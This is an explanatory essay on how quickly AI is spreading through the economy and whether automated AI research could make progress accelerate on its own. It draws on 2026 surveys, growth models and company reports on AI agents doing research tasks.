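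A bigger difference is that AI may do some of the redesign itself. Before a factory could benefit fully from electricity, somebody had to devise a better layout and the old building had to become worth replacing. A capable AI could study how an insurer handles claims, propose a better procedure, write the software for it and teach the staff to use it. It would have more trouble making it worthwhile to replace a warehouse that is still usable or a ten-year-old ship.

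The delay may therefore be much shorter in office work than in heavy industry. If a company's main equipment is software that it replaces every five years, the calculation used above for factories gives a delay of two and a half years instead of 20. The actual delay would probably be longer, because contracts and working habits can outlast software. Companies can already hire consultants and engineers to help them reorganise, yet reorganisation is still slow. AI would make that advice cheaper, but managers would still have to accept it.

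The supply of AI is fairly concentrated. Carollo and colleagues note that a handful of companies dominate the development of large language models in the United States. Open-weight models may be only months behind in ability, but fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI were using open-weight models in a March 2026 poll. Investors seem to expect a few firms to make large profits. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched in 2022. However, IBM's shareholders also did well without IBM taking over its customers' industries.

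### How far AI had spread by late 2026

American surveys differ widely on AI use, partly because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and in November 2025 it broadened the question to cover all business functions, so earlier figures are not directly comparable. In December 2026, Fortune reported the latest result from a Goldman Sachs tracker, which IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) also describes. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs* (2026), which also covers the tracker, puts AI use above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

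The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports the results for the third quarter of 2026. These results probably come from the same survey as Gallup's figures on employee engagement. For those figures, Gallup questioned a random sample of 21,648 adults in August, according to UA.News' *US employee engagement falls to lowest level since 2011*. The sampling error was about one percentage point.

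The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming also ask about time saved at work. Every quarter they survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online and weight the answers to match official data on population and employment. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports their results for generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

| What the survey measures | Result | Reported by |
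|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 25% | IBTimes UK |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | Kemp |
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2% | FRED Blog |
| Working hours in which people used generative AI | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Working hours that generative AI saved | 2.2% | FRED Blog |

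Surveys of AI use at work can also give conflicting results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that another group of researchers found it falling, while Gallup and the team behind the hours figures found it rising.

The share of workers who use AI doesn't show how much of their work it does. An employee who asks a chatbot for help with three emails a year counts as a user in Gallup's broadest figure. Hours are a better measure. AI helped workers during 6.3% of their hours, but they were still working during that time, so the 2.2% of hours it saved is a closer estimate of how much of their work it took over. Workers estimated these savings themselves, so they may be inaccurate. The figure also leaves out work that companies have handed entirely to AI, because workers have no hours on it to report.

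The share of hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach half of all hours in about 35 years. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach half in a little over eight years. Two years of data can't show which is more likely. AI could also help people for half of their hours without doing half of the work.

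In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten tasks that an official database rates as most important in that worker's occupation, and asked which ones the person did and which ones they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four-fifths of occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70% among the people who did it. Use was highest in analysis and writing and lowest in manual work and in dealing with people in person.

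AI's effect on companies' results was also modest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey, published by February 2026, in which 80% of firms saw no effect on their productivity or employment. Both surveys relied on companies' own judgements, and a firm may struggle to separate AI's effect from other changes that year.

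Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI in the national statistics "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres and the related stock market boom have raised American GDP by about 0.6%. But that gain comes from people and companies spending more, so it doesn't measure how much work AI does. Carollo and colleagues likewise think productivity growth picked up in recent years mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

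In the survey of hours, the share of hours saved rose by 0.6 percentage points in just under two years. If workers used all the extra time as productively as the rest of their hours, that would have added roughly a third of a percentage point a year to output per hour, a gain that would be easy to miss among the normal ups and downs in productivity.

Job losses have been small too. Between May 2023 and October 2026, American employers announced 208,000 layoffs they attributed to AI, a little over 0.1% of the country's jobs. This total excludes jobs companies stopped filling, and employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

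### Whether organisations set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI will transform society, but that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. If AI finds promising drugs faster, for example, patients may still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and his co-authors think such delays can be shortened. They want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster, and they criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

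*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It considers such technologies "normal", however large their effects. Discussing AI and productivity in Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026), the economist Martin Baily said that "Companies don't change that fast", because change is expensive and risky and managers may not understand the technology. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that AI's spread felt "surprisingly slow" compared with what was possible.

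The task survey gives this view some support. Workers who do very similar tasks can mostly buy the same AI models, yet many use them and many don't, a difference that the models' abilities can't easily explain. Bick and colleagues found that people who use AI for one task are more likely to use it for others, perhaps because learning to use it takes an initial effort. If so, as more people learn to use AI, they will use it for more of their tasks.

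Organisations have also adopted AI faster than they have changed how they work. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees, 41% said their organisation had adopted AI, and the figure had risen to 47% by the second quarter, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). But TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* reports that in February only about one in ten employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Factory owners were at a similar stage when they attached electric motors to their old shafts.

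These figures can't show that organisations would still determine how fast AI spreads if it were much more capable, because we would also expect slow change while AI can't do whole jobs. Kapoor and colleagues themselves report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their tests. At present, companies would have trouble handing most of their work to AI even if they reorganised immediately.

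Human-level AI could avoid much of the delay because companies could hire it like staff. A firm that takes on an accountant doesn't have to redesign its office, because the accountant reads the files, learns the firm's software and asks colleagues about anything unclear. An AI that could do the same would fit into the company as it is. Electric motors saved little money until owners rearranged their factories, but an AI accountant that cost half as much as a person would save money immediately, and the employer could reorganise later to save more.

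Someone still has to decide to use the AI. In Trammell and Korinek's model of machines that build more machines, owners use the machines as soon as doing so is profitable, but real managers may worry about who is liable for mistakes or whether they may share customers' records. Bick and colleagues suggest that concerns about compliance and privacy help explain why clerical workers use AI less than its abilities would predict. Such concerns may fade as AI builds up a record of good work, but that will take time.

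AI workers could also run new firms, which have nothing to redesign. Fast-growing industries electrified early for much the same reason. But new firms usually start small. If AI-run firms had 0.1% of an industry's sales, and their sales doubled every year relative to those of established firms, they would need ten years to reach 50%.

Online shopping has spread slowly, even though new online retailers had no existing shops to convert. Amazon opened in 1995, yet in 2024 online sales were only about 16% of American retail sales. AI-run firms might grow faster because they would not have to hire and train people, although an AI-run retailer would still need warehouses and vans.

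## Whether faster AI research carries over to other work

By late 2026, AI had changed research at AI companies far more than it had changed most other jobs. American workers estimated that generative AI saved them about 2% of their working hours. According to OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Faster AI research would help an UberTool only if the improvements carried over to the work it meant to take over, such as accounting, haulage and nursing. A company might build AI that is superb at improving AI but mediocre at the work its customers need. It might also leave its research to people and pay for better AI with what it earns from ordinary work.

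### The core loop and two kinds of capability

In the model that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026, the core loop runs from algorithms to AI capabilities and back. For example, if researchers halve the computation needed to train an AI system, they can train a more capable one on the same chips, which then helps them find the next improvement sooner. As before, progress accelerates by itself when e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) is greater than 1, where e₁ is the direct effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones and e₂ × e₃ is the strength of the core loop.

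The core loop doesn't include any customers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help with AI research, and broad ones, which raise output across the economy. Writing faster code for a chip would be a narrow capability in this sense, and settling an insurance claim would be a broad one. Only narrow capabilities feed the loop. Broad capabilities also improve as algorithms get better, but they accelerate only if

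e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) + p > 1

Here e₃ is how strongly narrow capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency, and p is the percentage change in the response of broad capabilities for each 1% rise in efficiency. If p is −0.3, each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3%.

In an earlier example, the first two terms came to 1.1, so AI research accelerated. With p at −0.3, the total for broad capabilities is 0.8. After algorithmic efficiency had doubled ten times, it would be growing twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities would be growing a quarter as fast. The AI company's researchers would see progress speed up, while an insurer that bought its models would get smaller improvements each year.

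Faster AI research might not carry over to other work if broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. An AI can check a faster algorithm by running it, but it has no such test for whether it has dealt well with a grieving customer. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They expect the gains to include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics, games and software.

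The loop could also stall within AI research, because any step of training that AI can't improve would become a bottleneck. Some steps also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's computing power can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining steps.

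They admit that real capabilities don't divide so neatly. An AI built to do well on research benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples during use. Such a model could learn an insurer's procedures much as a new employee does, and the acceleration in AI research could quickly spread to many other kinds of work.

### Paying for better AI with revenue

In the fuller version of the model, where revenue from AI pays for chips and data, progress accelerates by itself if the contributions of three channels add up to more than 1. The numbers in the last column of the table are invented.

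| Channel | What happens | Strength | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI helps to find better algorithms | (e₂ × e₃) / (1 − e₁) | 0.60 |
| Training | Revenue buys data and computing power for training | v × (t + d) | 0.32 |
| Experiments | Revenue buys computing power for research | v × e₃ × (x + q) / (1 − e₁) | 0.24 |

In these formulas, revenue rises by v% when AI becomes 1% more capable. Capability rises by t% with 1% more computing power for training and by d% with 1% more data. The pace of algorithmic improvement rises by x% with 1% more computing power for experiments and by q% with 1% more for running AI researchers. The example sets e₁ at 0.5, e₂ at 0.6, e₃ at 0.5, v at 0.8, t at 0.3, d at 0.1, x at 0.2 and q at 0.1. The research channel alone is below 1, but the three channels together add up to 1.16.

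The training channel works without automated research or new algorithms. Suppose AI contributes nothing to research, so e₂ and q are zero, but 1% more capable AI brings in 2% more revenue. The training channel then contributes 0.8 and the experiments channel 0.4, so progress accelerates even though people come up with all the ideas. Whether this is self-improvement depends, as before, on whether the chips count as part of the loop.

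Cunningham and colleagues allow the revenue to be either a country's output or the income of a single AI company. The second reading matters more for UberTool, because one company can often buy more chips without pushing up their price. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening to some extent. Revenue at AI companies has grown roughly threefold a year, but investors still supply most of the money these companies spend, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect.

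Whether faster AI research carries over to other work also depends on sales. A company that kept its AI private would have to earn the money for computing power by doing other firms' work itself, before its AI was good enough to dominate their industries. Even with the money, it might not be able to get computing power quickly. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

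Secrecy could also weaken the research channel by limiting how much organisations share. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026, describes how shared improvements can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

Suppose that each improvement at any of four companies leads to 0.5 further improvements at the same company and 0.2 at each of the other three. The total is 1.1, so improvements compound across the industry. If one company stops sharing, the total for each of the others falls to 0.9, and the process dies out at all four. The secretive company could continue alone only if each of its improvements led to more than one further improvement there, instead of 0.5.

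### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether the research channel was already strong enough by itself to sustain the loop. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, which implies that research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to maintain the pace. Based on past models, they estimated that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% per point.

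Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been about 9% per point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. At 9% per point, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and progress slows down unless people add staff or chips.

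The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Staff judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated it. Research also requires computing power, so making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive. The survey appeared in Anthropic's documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain may not correspond to the 16 points.

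But the average may understate the value of the latest points. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency for large models range from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. It is also unclear how fast research effort is growing, because OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The second row of this table shows the published calculation, and the other rows change its inputs.

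| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 15% |

If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort has only tripled each year, a 9% gain would be enough, and AI research would already have passed the threshold.

Spending is another way to check this. Older studies imply that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. That would raise total research effort by 15% only if AI researchers took up at least half of the research budget, and no company publishes this share.

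Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into tasks and finds that the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of work each chip does on them must both at least double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. If only the share of tasks grows, a company spreads the same chips over more tasks. If only the work per chip grows, the tasks that people still do become a bottleneck.

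Tadepalli's central estimate is that work per chip doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of effort. The corresponding figure for the share of tasks is 3.45, well above the threshold. In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The figure for the share of tasks comes from the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. OpenAI's results suggest that length alone is a poor guide to which tasks AI can do. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code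 that serves models to users.

Tadepalli's 49% is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that AI was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in September, because the 49% is about whether it eventually would if recent trends continued.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a more dramatic result. In their simulation, AI has already fully automated software research and has automated 5% of other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output funds more research. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers. Their results differ mostly because this simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the hardest step to reach.

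In that model, bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads to other tasks fast enough. Whether it does is closely related to whether narrow capabilities carry over to broad ones. If AI improved only at AI research, automation elsewhere might stay near 5%, and bottlenecks would probably prevent the explosion.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, judgement-based odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. On these estimates, chip production is the most likely to sustain acceleration. It is also the loop most like ordinary industrial growth, because it consists largely of building more chips.

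### Which jobs AI takes over first

In their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. They argued that research requires much more than reasoning. An American occupational survey lists 14 main tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six, including just one of the five most important, because the others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They thought an AI that could do all of this could already do most other jobs.

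The argument is weaker for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of AI work per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

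Nothing comparable has happened in most other jobs, so the change has come to AI research first, the reverse of what Erdil and Barnett expected. Their prediction could still come true, because it was about AI taking over research completely, and agents that fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks are far from doing that.

Cost may explain part of the difference. At list prices of $2,400 a day, AI for one researcher would cost about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few employers would spend that much to help a bookkeeper, even if the AI were equally good at bookkeeping. OpenAI also makes its own models and has staff who are unusually good at using them.

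The details are more favorable to Erdil and Barnett. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Communication and analysis are also a large part of office work, so AI may be better at the parts of research that resemble other jobs than at those specific to AI companies. The comparison is rough because researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warned that some of the improvement since March might come from changes in which tasks they chose.

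Most of the important ideas still came from people. Infobae reports that researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

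OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If 60% of a team with agents can match the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much less than the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Both figures are guesses by people who use the tools every day, and neither company checked them by taking the tools away.

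It is hard to tell whether all this has made AI improve faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) compares two estimates. OpenAI's version of the capabilities index shows leading models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, the periods overlap, and companies were also adding staff and chips.

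OpenAI's researchers thought that people were still better at judging which ideas were worth pursuing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested a related skill, choosing experiments and interpreting the results once someone else had set the problem. They gave AI models eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each model described its experiments in words, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip. Every model used the same coding agent, so the test didn't depend on the models' own programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work in the same way and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

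Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The test had only eight problems, so the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The best models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts' results, had doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without the same acceleration. Models were therefore reaching a good human result much sooner, but their progress beyond it was not accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn had also chosen problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. Narrow capabilities should improve fastest under those conditions, so the test is weak evidence about work that lacks them.

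Such results can still change forecasts a great deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments would by itself lead to a singularity rose from 51% to 88%. That calculation assumes the trend continues and that eight test problems represent research at the leading companies.

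### Whether computing power limits the loop

Better AI researchers may not help much if they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this response implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing power and research labour. At that level, a company short of chips could largely make up for it with more or better researchers.

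The result reverses when Whitfill and Wu allow for the growing size of AI models. A company that wants to know whether a method will work on its largest models may have to test it at nearly that size. If the company has ten times as much computing power but its models need ten times as much, it can run no more of these tests than before. When Whitfill and Wu count large experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity is about zero. A million AI researchers would then have to wait for the same few experiments. Under this version, software could set off an explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could also have done so, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

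They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and had to estimate many of the wages. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate, which suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time could make both wrong.

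The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *TasteVal* gives some reason to think that AI can stretch a limited supply of chips, because choosing experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having a chip that runs 2.3 times as fast. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that computing power could become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear. Experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company had also given its researchers more computing power.

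A test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, points to another limit. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on a run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. If the agents had run out of good ideas, extra chips would not have helped them much.

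Another difficulty is that most past improvements in algorithms have worked best on very large models. If companies stopped buying chips, they might be unable to use many of the algorithms that AI discovered. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their companies kept buying more chips, and that an AI limited to a fixed number might look for different ones.

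Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on training and experiments, so including them would probably lower the 49%. Time could also be a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten each round of the loop. For example, if every new model took at least a month to train and test, developers could complete at most 12 rounds a year, even if better ideas made each round more productive.

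AI could keep improving despite a shortage of computing power, because companies can buy more chips. Progress would then depend more on how much companies could spend on training and experiments, and on how quickly factories could produce chips, which would favour rich companies over clever ones. A takeover of most industries within a few years would be harder, but it could still happen over several decades.

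### How to tell which route AI is taking

AI companies could settle much of this with records they already keep. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how much they spend on each research input, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The efficiency figure would be especially useful. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how much more work each chip does every year would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with only 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for this measure and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

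To test the 15% threshold directly, a company could give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to the rest, then compare what the teams achieved. It could also vary each team's staff and computing power, which would help to resolve Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

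To find out whether the gains carry over, researchers would also need records of which tasks AI does in other industries and how much firms in those industries produce. If AI research sped up for several years while both hardly changed, the acceleration would be mostly confined to AI research.

Companies have little commercial reason to publish such data. OpenAI says AI laboratories should have to report signs of recursive self-improvement, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes visibility into automated AI research its first priority.

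Even if AI drove its own progress and then took over most industries, the takeover might have been possible without self-improvement. To judge whether it was, one would have to estimate how long people would have needed without AI's help. If AI made research three times as fast and reached human level in four years, people might have done the same research alone in about 12 years, provided they could still have paid for the chips. A single owner would find the slower route harder, because its rivals would have 12 years to catch up instead of four.
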